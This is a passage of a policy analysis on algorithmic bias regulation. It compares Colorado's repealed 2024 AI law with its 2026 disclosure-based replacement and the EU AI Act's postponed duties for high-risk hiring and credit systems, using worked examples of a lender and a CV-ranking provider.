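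## Colorado's law on impact assessments, repealed before it took effect

In May 2024 Colorado passed a law to make companies look for discrimination before anyone had to sue. Most businesses that used AI to help decide who got a loan, a job or a home would have had to write an impact assessment and update it every year. Colorado replaced the law two years later, before enforcing any of it. The new law, due to apply from 1 January 2027, requires companies to tell people about automated decisions and helps people challenge mistakes, but it doesn't require anyone to check for bias.

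### A lender under the 2024 law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI that made, or was a "substantial factor" in, important decisions about education, jobs, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. It required developers and deployers to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". It defined this as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavoured people because of race, sex, age, disability, limited English or another protected trait, whether or not anyone intended it.

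Suppose a Denver company with 80 employees makes personal loans online. It buys a model that scores applicants on how likely they are to repay, and it refuses anyone who scores below a cutoff.

The developer would have had to give the lender documents on the model's purpose, training data and known limits, and on how it had tested the model for discrimination. The law listed model cards as one way to do this. The developer could have withheld trade secrets.

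Before using the model, the lender would have had to write a risk management policy that named the staff and procedures for finding discrimination. The policy would have had to be reasonable in light of a recognised framework, such as the one from NIST, the US standards agency. The lender would also have had to complete an impact assessment covering the model's purpose and benefits, its inputs and outputs, the measures of its performance, any foreseeable risk of discrimination, what the lender had done about that risk, and how it would monitor the model. The lender would not have had to include anything it could not reasonably know.

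The law would have required the lender to tell applicants about the model before deciding. It would also have required the lender to give anyone it refused the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a human reviewer.

The law would have required the lender to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial change to the model. The lender would also have had to check each year that the model wasn't causing discrimination. If it found discrimination, it would have had 90 days to tell the state attorney general. A developer that learned of discrimination from its own tests, or from a credible report by a customer, would have had to tell the attorney general and every other customer it knew of. One lender's discovery could have protected applicants at many other lenders.

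Only the attorney general could enforce the law. He could demand an assessment, but the public couldn't obtain it through a records request. A company that followed the rules was presumed to have used reasonable care. One that found and fixed a violation through its own review had a defence if it also followed a recognised risk framework. These protections partly addressed the fear that keeps companies from writing down what they find, but they didn't apply in private lawsuits.

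The law's main weakness was that it did not specify how to look for discrimination. It set no statistical test and required no outside auditor. For example, the developer of the hospital risk score could have truthfully reported that its model predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients.

### Two years of attempts to change it

Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, the National Law Review reported. He objected to the law's complex compliance rules and to regulating the results of AI systems regardless of intent.

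A state task force of legislators, companies and consumer advocates reported in February 2025. Its members agreed on some small changes but not on the duty of reasonable care or the exemption for small businesses. A bill to narrow the law failed that May. In August, legislators brought several rival plans to a special session. One unsuccessful bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning implementing consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*, would have relied on the state's general consumer protection law. The two sides couldn't agree on how developers and deployers should share liability, so legislators only moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to a later update to Werner's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024). A working group set up by Polis then drafted a replacement based on disclosure,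 according to Boudjalis's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*.

### xAI's lawsuit and federal pressure

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the 2024 law. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reported that the suit made six constitutional claims, mostly about free speech and equal protection. xAI argued that developing an AI model is a form of expression, which is easier to argue for a chatbot such as xAI's Grok than for a credit-scoring model.

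The Justice Department (2026) joined the case on 24 April. It argued that Colorado's law unconstitutionally made companies prevent unintended disparities by race and sex. It would soon make a similar argument about federal employment law. It also objected to the law's exception for systems used only to widen a pool of applicants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". That objection was more specific to Colorado, and legislators could have met it by deleting one clause.

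The intervention followed an executive order of December 2025, which Proskauer describes as a process for discouraging, challenging and potentially overriding state AI laws. The order created an AI Litigation Task Force, and the administration published a framework for national legislation in March 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg. Overriding a state law requires Congress or a court, because a president can't repeal one by order. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. The Colorado case was the first time the administration used litigation to limit states' power over AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

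The attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed with xAI and the Justice Department to pause the case, and a magistrate judge approved the pause on 27 April. The pause barred Weiser from penalising any violation that occurred up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. The Denver Gazette reported that xAI had 28 days after Colorado adopted new rules or a new law to make that request. HR Dive noted that the company could instead amend its complaint.

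Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. The bill had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The lawsuit probably added urgency, but legislators had been trying to amend the 2024 law for more than a year. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the old duties seem to have formally applied from 30 June 2026, but Weiser had confirmed that he would not enforce them, according to Lowenstein Sandler.

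### The same lender under the new law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when an automated output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects its outcome, so it covers the lender's cutoff.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Required | Dropped, though other discrimination laws still apply |
| Risk programme and yearly impact assessment | Required, with an exception for some small deployers | Dropped |
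| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Developer's documents | Uses, data, limits, and how it tested for discrimination | Uses, data, and known limits and risks |
| Notice before a decision | Direct to the applicant where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of a refusal | Required | Required within 30 days |
| Correction of data | Required | Required for facts, but not for scores or opinions |
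| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |
| Records | Assessments, for three years after the system's last use | Proof of compliance, for three years after each decision |

The lender posts a notice on its application page. When it refuses a woman's application, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the model's part in it. It must also explain how she can learn the model's name, version and developer, and what kinds of data the model used. The lender can put all this in the refusal notice that federal credit law already requires.

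The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have required the lender's letter to give specific reasons, such as her credit score and length of employment, and to state any risk score behind the refusal. A reference to "internal standards" would not have been enough.

Suppose the letter leads her to find someone else's unpaid debt in her file. She can have it corrected and ask for a human review. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overrule the decision, and examine the underlying evidence rather than simply accept the model's output. This standard is stricter than the 2024 law's, which only mentioned human review, although the words "commercially reasonable" give the lender some room to refuse a review.

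The new law also improves on the old one in two ways. Developers must tell deployers about updates likely to affect a model's results, so the lender would know when to test again. And if someone sues under Colorado's discrimination laws, the court divides responsibility between developer and deployer according to fault. Neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. A developer is liable only if the lender used the model as intended, but that liability still gives the developer a reason to test.

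Enforcement may be weak. The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, until that rule expires in 2030. Legislators gave his department $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming it needed 0.4 of an extra employee. Most of the duties also don't apply to health care providers and insurers covered by federal privacy law, except when they hire people. A Colorado hospital could use a risk score like the one described earlier after giving patients only a general notice about advanced technology.

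### Why refusal letters can't reveal a pattern

Consumer and civil rights groups have a strong argument against relying on notices, because bias is a difference between groups and each notice describes one person. Suppose the lender's model treats a recent change of address as a sign of risk. It assesses 1,000 Black and 1,000 White applicants with similar incomes and debts, and refuses 60% of recent movers and 10% of everyone else.

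| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Moved in the past year | 500 | 200 |
| Recent movers refused | 300 | 120 |
| Others refused | 50 | 80 |
| Total refused | 350 | 200 |

Every rejection letter can be accurate even though Black applicants are 75% more likely to be turned down. If a letter tells an applicant she was rejected because she moved recently, and she did, she has no error to correct. A human reviewer who sees only her file may well agree with the model's decision. To find out whether the model is biased, someone has to compare the two groups, then check whether recent movers who did get loans repaid them less often. Only the lender and perhaps the developer have the records to do this, and the new law lets them keep those records without making the comparison.

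The letters could still help people who want to sue. Derek Mobley, who is suing Workday, had to infer that software had rejected him, whereas a refused applicant in Colorado will be able to find out the model's name and developer. An advocacy group could collect hundreds of letters about the same model, but only from people the lender had refused, so it couldn't calculate how often the model refused each demographic group.

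It is less certain that the 2024 law would have exposed the pattern. A careful lender would have estimated applicants' race from their names and addresses and compared the results, but a careless one might have calculated an impact ratio of 0.65/0.80 = 0.81, noted that this passed the four-fifths rule, and stopped there. The law could also have discouraged thorough testing, because companies would have had to report only the discrimination they found.

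### The case for repeal, and what compliance costs

Businesses could reasonably complain that the 2024 law was vague. A lender couldn't know in advance which risks a court would call "reasonably foreseeable" or how much testing counted as "reasonable care". A factor was "substantial" if it assisted in a decision and was capable of changing the result, which could describe almost any score an employee looked at. Small deployers in particular would have had to answer for models they hadn't designed and often couldn't inspect.

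The law partly addressed this. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the risk programme and assessment if they used a system as intended, didn't train it on their own data, and gave consumers any suitable assessment from the developer. Others could write one assessment for several similar systems, or reuse one they had written for another law. The Denver lender, with 80 employees, would still have needed a risk programme and an assessment.

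There is hardly any evidence on what this would have cost. The law never took effect, so no company has reported the cost of a full year under it. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, said that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs for the new law's draft rules either. California's privacy agency has estimated first-year costs of about $1.2 billion for a package of rules that includes automated decisions. But the package also requires cybersecurity audits, so the figure is little help in estimating the cost of checking a credit model for bias.

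The complaint about small deployers is a good reason to give the main testing duty to developers. A developer can test one model on many customers' records and share the results with all of them, which costs far less than having each lender repeat the work. Colorado could have dropped the paperwork and kept the testing duty, the part of the law most likely to find bias, but it gave up both.

### The argument over the new rules

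The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027. He published a revised draft on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups asked for more time to comply. Crenshaw requested at least 12 months after publication, because the attorney general had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".

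They also disagree about which decisions the law covers. Under the October draft, the state presumes that a model influenced a decision if the person deciding saw the model's output and decided consistently with it. The company can rebut this by showing, for example, that its employee independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw objects that the presumption would apply even to an employee who reached the same conclusion for separate reasons, so the rule treats correlation as causation. That is true, but only the company knows how its staff used the output. New York's hiring law has no such presumption, and outsiders can't tell which employers it covers.

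Consumer groups think the draft is too weak. In a joint comment with two other organisations, the privacy group EPIC called the rules a positive step but said they would let deployers evade responsibility.

xAI's lawsuit could still affect the new law. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that it might delay the law. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected the law to take effect on 1 January. The new law should be easier to defend because it omits the old law's duty to prevent disparate impact and its exception for diversity.

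### Which other laws call for a bias test

Several other American rules on automated decisions are already in force or will be soon, while the European Union has postponed many of its own. Some of these rules give companies more reason than others to test for bias.

| Law or bill | Status | Bias test |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Replaced before enforcement | Required a yearly check but no particular test, and rewarded companies that found and fixed problems |
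| Colorado, 2026 | Due on 1 January 2027 | Neither requires nor rewards one |
| California's employment rules | In force since October 2025 | Reward one |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Due on 1 January 2027 | Reward one for some hiring and admissions tools |
| Illinois's employment law | In force since January 2026 | Neither requires nor expressly rewards one |
| Federal Algorithmic Accountability Act | Proposed | Would require one |

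California's employment rules ban automated systems that discriminate against applicants or workers. If someone sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what it did about the results. An employer that cites its tests in its defense would probably have to disclose them, which makes it harder to take credit for testing while hiding bad results. Employers must also keep the system's records for four years.

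California's privacy rules cover larger businesses whose systems make important decisions without meaningful human involvement. People can generally opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a business doesn't have to offer this for a tool that only assesses ability for hiring or admission, provided the tool works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Employers that want this exception therefore have a good reason to test their tools. Businesses must also write risk assessments, though these are mainly about privacy. Colorado's law is broader in other ways, since it has no minimum company size and covers tools that merely assist a human.

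Illinois's ban on discriminatory AI in employment also bars employers from using ZIP codes as a proxy for race or other protected traits. An employer there may test its AI for bias to avoid liability, but the law doesn't specifically count that testing in the employer's favor.

The Algorithmic Accountability Act, first introduced in Congress in 2019 and most recently in 2025, would go furthest. It would make large companies assess automated systems used in decisions about jobs, credit, housing and similar matters, and send summaries to the Federal Trade Commission. The assessments would have to examine whether a system performs differently by race, sex, age, disability and other traits. A lender covered by the bill would have to compare groups of applicants, and could then notice how its model treated people who had recently moved. Congress has never passed the bill, and it has little chance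 under an administration that went to court against Colorado's weaker law.

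## The European Union's AI Act and its delayed duties

The European Union has kept a more detailed duty to look for discrimination than the one Colorado repealed, but it has delayed the date when companies must comply. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, tries to make bias checks part of how companies build "high-risk" products. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved them to December 2027 for stand-alone software and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up copy of the amended Act.

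### Building a CV-ranking system under the Act

Suppose a company in Lyon develops software that ranks job applications and sells it to employers. The Act calls the company a provider and the employers deployers. Article 6 and Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, classify software for filtering applications or evaluating candidates as high-risk. An American company selling the same software in the EU would have the same duties.

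Article 6 makes exceptions for software that doesn't materially influence a decision, such as a tool that only converts CVs into a common format. These exceptions don't cover the ranking system, because they never apply to software that profiles people, and predicting how well someone will do a job is profiling. This rule is clearer than New York's test of how much weight an employer gives a score. A provider that claims an exception has to write down its reasons and register the tool.

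Article 9 requires the provider to list the ways its system could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, reduce those risks, and test the system before sale. The provider has to set its metrics and thresholds in advance, so it can't run a dozen fairness metrics and keep only the ones that look good. But the provider chooses the metrics and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

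Article 10 requires the provider to check the data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to prevent or reduce them. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" of the people the system will assess. If women over 40 sent only 4% of the past applications, the provider would have to consider whether that was enough.

A less prominent part of Article 10 could prove more useful. It requires providers to address their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". The makers of the hospital risk score would have had to address their assumption that spending measured illness. The Lyon company would have to do the same if it treated recruiters' past choices as a measure of ability. Someone still has to question these assumptions, but New York's audits don't cover them at all.

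The provider then writes technical documentation (Article 11), which it must keep for ten years. The system must record events automatically (Article 12), and the provider and employer must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A rejected applicant who takes a year to suspect a problem may find that the logs have been deleted. Article 13 requires instructions that resemble a model card, with accuracy figures, known risks and, "when appropriate", results for particular groups.

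Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that a trained person can understand their limits and overrule them. This helps an applicant whose CV the software has misread. But recruiters probably won't notice that older women tend to rank low, because, like the doctors in the hospital case, they see one person at a time.

If the ranking system runs on another company's language model, Article 25 requires a written agreement on the information and technical access the provider needs. This addresses a common complaint from companies that build on models they can't inspect. Under the same article, an employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank CVs may itself become the provider, with all the duties above. The chatbot's developer doesn't have to help if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

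### Who checks the provider's work

Before selling a system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment (Article 43) to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For hiring software, the provider does this through "internal control", checking its own documents and processes against the Act. It then signs a declaration (Article 47) and adds the CE mark (Article 48), which also appears on toys and electrical goods in Europe. An employer could easily mistake the mark for independent approval.

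| Step | Article | Who outside the company can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the system | 6 | An authority, afterwards |
| Manage risks | 9 | An authority, on request |
| Examine the data for bias | 10 | An authority, on request |
| Write technical documentation | 11 | An authority, on request |
| Keep logs | 12 | An authority, on request, and employers that hold them |
| Write instructions | 13 | Employers, and the public through an EU database |
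| Design human oversight | 14 | Employers, when they use the system |
| Assess conformity | 43 | Nobody before sale |
| Register the system | 49 | The public |
| Monitor it after sale | 72 | An authority, on request |
| Report serious incidents | 73 | The authority that receives the report |

Among the stand-alone systems, only biometric ones such as face recognition may need a "notified body", an outside organisation that a government has approved to assess products. Providers of these systems can still assess themselves if they fully apply official European standards, so publishing a standard for face recognition could reduce outside checking. AI in medical devices and other regulated products follows the procedure in the law on that product, which often involves a notified body. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring tools without a new law, after considering how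 well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

National authorities have strong powers once a system is on sale. Article 74 lets them examine the documentation and the training and test data, and get the source code if everything else is insufficient. Under Article 79, they can order a provider to fix a system or withdraw it. Article 82 lets them act against a system that meets every requirement but still endangers people's rights. Anyone can complain to them under Article 85.

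Public bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain the documents, and can ask for a technical test if the documents don't settle whether someone broke the law. Under the 2026 changes to Article 77, their requests go through the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. A slow authority could therefore delay an equality body's investigation, although the equality body keeps any powers it has under other laws to question a company directly.

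The maximum fine for a provider that breaks these rules is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, it is the lower of the two. A provider with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore pay up to €30 million, and one with a turnover of €5 million could pay up to €150,000.

Article 73 counts a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights as a serious incident. If a provider learns that its system has probably caused unlawful discrimination, it has at most 15 days to tell the authority. This duty resembles the one Colorado dropped but has a much shorter deadline. However, it may be unclear whether a gap between groups is unlawful until a court decides, so a provider could persuade itself that it has nothing to report.

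### Which deployers must assess the effect on rights

An employer that uses the ranking system must follow the system's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee it, tell applicants that it is being used, and stop using it if it appears to endanger their rights (Article 26). A rejected applicant can ask how the system affected the decision (Article 86). Most private employers don't have to write an impact assessment.

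Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city would have to assess the CV-ranking system before using it to hire clerks, but a supermarket chain with far more applicants would not. An ordinary private bank would have to assess the model it uses to score borrowers, but not the one it uses to choose its staff.

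The assessment describes how, when and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, and what specific harm each could suffer. It also describes how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The deployer sends the results to the authority but doesn't need its approval. Public bodies also publish a summary in the EU database.

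Article 27 doesn't require the deployer to measure results by group. A city could name older women as a group at risk, rely on the provider's figures, and never compare outcomes between groups of its own applicants. Amsterdam's welfare model passed reviews of this kind and still proved biased in its trial. The penalty for skipping the assessment may depend on the country, because the Act's list of duties carrying the €15 million fine includes Article 26 but not Article 27.

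### Testing with data on ethnicity and health

The Lyon company can test for bias by sex and age fairly easily. Testing by ethnicity or disability is harder, because the General Data Protection Regulation forbids using data on either unless an exception applies. Consent is a doubtful basis in hiring, because an applicant may fear that refusing will count against her. Estimating ethnicity from surnames, as some US lenders do, may not avoid the restriction, because the EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that it also covers data that reveal such facts indirectly.

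The original Act made an exception for bias testing, but only for providers of high-risk systems. Providers often have no applicants of their own, and the employers that do have them couldn't use the exception. The 2026 regulation moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI. The European Parliament and Council explain that deployers can also cause bias, and that bias can arise in tools outside the high-risk rules, such as some that score applications for permits and licences.

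The tester may use the data only when strictly necessary, and must show that other data, including artificial or anonymised records, would not be adequate. It must replace names with codes where possible, restrict and record access, and explain in writing why it needed the data. It must not share the data with anyone else, and must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

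This caution is reasonable because a file of job applicants' ethnicity and illnesses would do great harm if an employer misused it, as the Dutch tax authority misused data on citizenship. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities warned that the Commission's draft was too loose, and the final text restored the test of strict necessity.

But two of the conditions make testing harder. If an employer finds that the ranking system disadvantages disabled applicants, it can't send their records to the provider, the company that could retrain the model. The provider could instead write a test for the employer to run and receive only totals for each group, as journalists did with Amsterdam's data. The duty to delete is also a problem because bias can return when the applicants or the underlying model change. The company would then have to collect the data again, and an authority might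 be unable to repeat the first test because the original data had been deleted.

Article 4a permits deployers, and providers of systems that aren't high-risk, to test for bias but doesn't require them to. An employer worried about lawsuits can still decide not to test. One that does test will find that some applicants decline to give their ethnicity, which was a serious weakness in New York's audits.

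### What the EU postponed and why

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed the delay on 19 November 2025. The final regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It took effect three days later, less than a week before the duties for hiring software were due to start.

| Date | What applies |
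|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as inferring emotions at work, and a duty to promote staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, including hiring tools |
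| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The law firm Cobalt stresses that the disclosure duties were not postponed. The wider permission to use sensitive data also already applies, so providers can start testing before they have to. The right to an explanation formally applied from August 2026, but the rules on high-risk systems that it depends on don't yet apply, so rejected applicants probably can't use it. In the meantime, European laws against discrimination cover hiring by software.

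The official reasons for the delay are that technical standards and guidance were late, that governments were slow to set up the authorities, and that keeping the old date would have greatly increased companies' costs. These reasons are fair for the formal assessment, since a small provider can't easily tell how much data is "sufficiently representative" without a figure. But it doesn't need a standard to write down what its model predicts, or to compare results for men and women. The EU could have kept the old date for those duties and postponed the rest.

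Many civil society groups opposed the delay. In November 2025 more than a hundred organisations and trade unions signed an open letter against the wider package of digital reforms, which they called the largest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Campaigners and the data protection authorities also objected to a plan to end registration for tools that providers had classified as not high-risk. Without registration, authorities would have struggled to find providers that had wrongly exempted themselves. The final regulation kept registration but reduced the information required.

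The delay may matter for much longer than 16 months because of Article 111. If the Lyon company sells its first copy before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties won't apply to that system unless the company later significantly changes its design. The European Parliament and Council confirm that the company can go on selling new copies of the unchanged system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but private employers could use an old system indefinitely.

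This gives providers a reason to release products early and possibly to leave bias uncorrected. If a provider reduced bias in 2028 by changing what its model predicts, as the hospital score's makers did, an authority might well treat that as a significant change and require full compliance, while the biased version would have stayed exempt. The problem should shrink with time, because companies redesign most software every few years. The EU could remove it by letting providers keep the exemption when they make changes that only reduce bias.

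### What technical standards can settle

Under Article 40, authorities presume that a system meets the Act's requirements if the provider has followed the official European standards that cover them. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write these standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted special measures to finish the main standards by late 2026. In July 2026 the amending regulation still described the standards as late. One draft, prEN 18283, deals specifically with managing bias.

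A good standard on bias could settle a lot of practical questions, such as how many people a test needs. Let p₁ and p₂ be the selection rates of two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary statistical test at the 5% level, a provider needs about this many people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose the ranking system advances 40% of men and 32% of women, an impact ratio of 0.8. The formula gives a sample of about 560 people per group to detect this gap reliably. With 100 per group, the provider would detect it about one time in five. The rest of the time, it could honestly report that it found no significant difference. A standard could require adequate samples, results for combined groups such as older women, and a written justification for the choice of quantity the model predicts.

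The standard on bias can't settle how large a gap between groups is acceptable. EU equality law allows a neutral rule that disadvantages a group if the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Whether an employer's rule passes that test depends on the job and on what else the employer could have done. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued that European courts judge such cases in context and haven't set consistent numerical thresholds. A provider could therefore follow the standard fully, and an employer that used its system could still lose a discrimination case.

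Standards organisations are private bodies, and many of the people who draft their documents work for companies. These drafters are well qualified to choose a sample size, but they have no mandate to decide how much inequality in hiring is acceptable. If the standards deal poorly with fundamental rights, Article 41 allows the Commission to write its own specifications.

### Self-assessment and the authorities behind it

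Self-assessment should improve the work of companies that already want to assess their systems properly. The fairness adviser at the invented rental company, for example, could tell the head of product that it would be illegal to sell a high-risk system without examining its data for bias. Requiring outside approval for every hiring tool would be slow and expensive, and there may not be enough qualified assessors.

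It will do much less about a company that wants to finish quickly. Such a provider can choose an easy metric, test it on a small sample, judge the remaining risk acceptable and sign the declaration. Its file would contain every required heading, so an authority would have to read it closely, and probably repeat the test, to discover how weak the assessment was. The threat of that inspection would make self-assessment credible, so the design depends heavily on the authorities.

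There isn't much reason yet for confidence in the national authorities. Governments were supposed to name them by August 2025, and a year later the EU was citing delays in setting them up as a reason to postpone the duties. Article 70 requires enough permanent staff with expertise in AI, data and fundamental rights, but such people are scarce and companies pay them well. The Commission's AI Office will take over some large cases, because it supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those that form part of very large online platforms. The national authority would still supervise a small company's CV-ranking system built on another company's model. If it couldn't get the information it needed about the model, it could ask the AI Office, which would have 30 days to provide whatever the Office considered relevant.

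New York's experience suggests that authorities shouldn't wait for complaints. Unlike New York's agency, they will have a list of the hiring systems on sale, because the EU database will include all but the older exempt ones. Even an authority with a few analysts could pick ten systems from it at random each year, demand the test data, rerun the bias tests and publish the results. By August 2028, when the duties for hiring tools will have applied for only eight months, the Commission has to report on whether the authorities have enough money and staff, and on the fines they have imposed.
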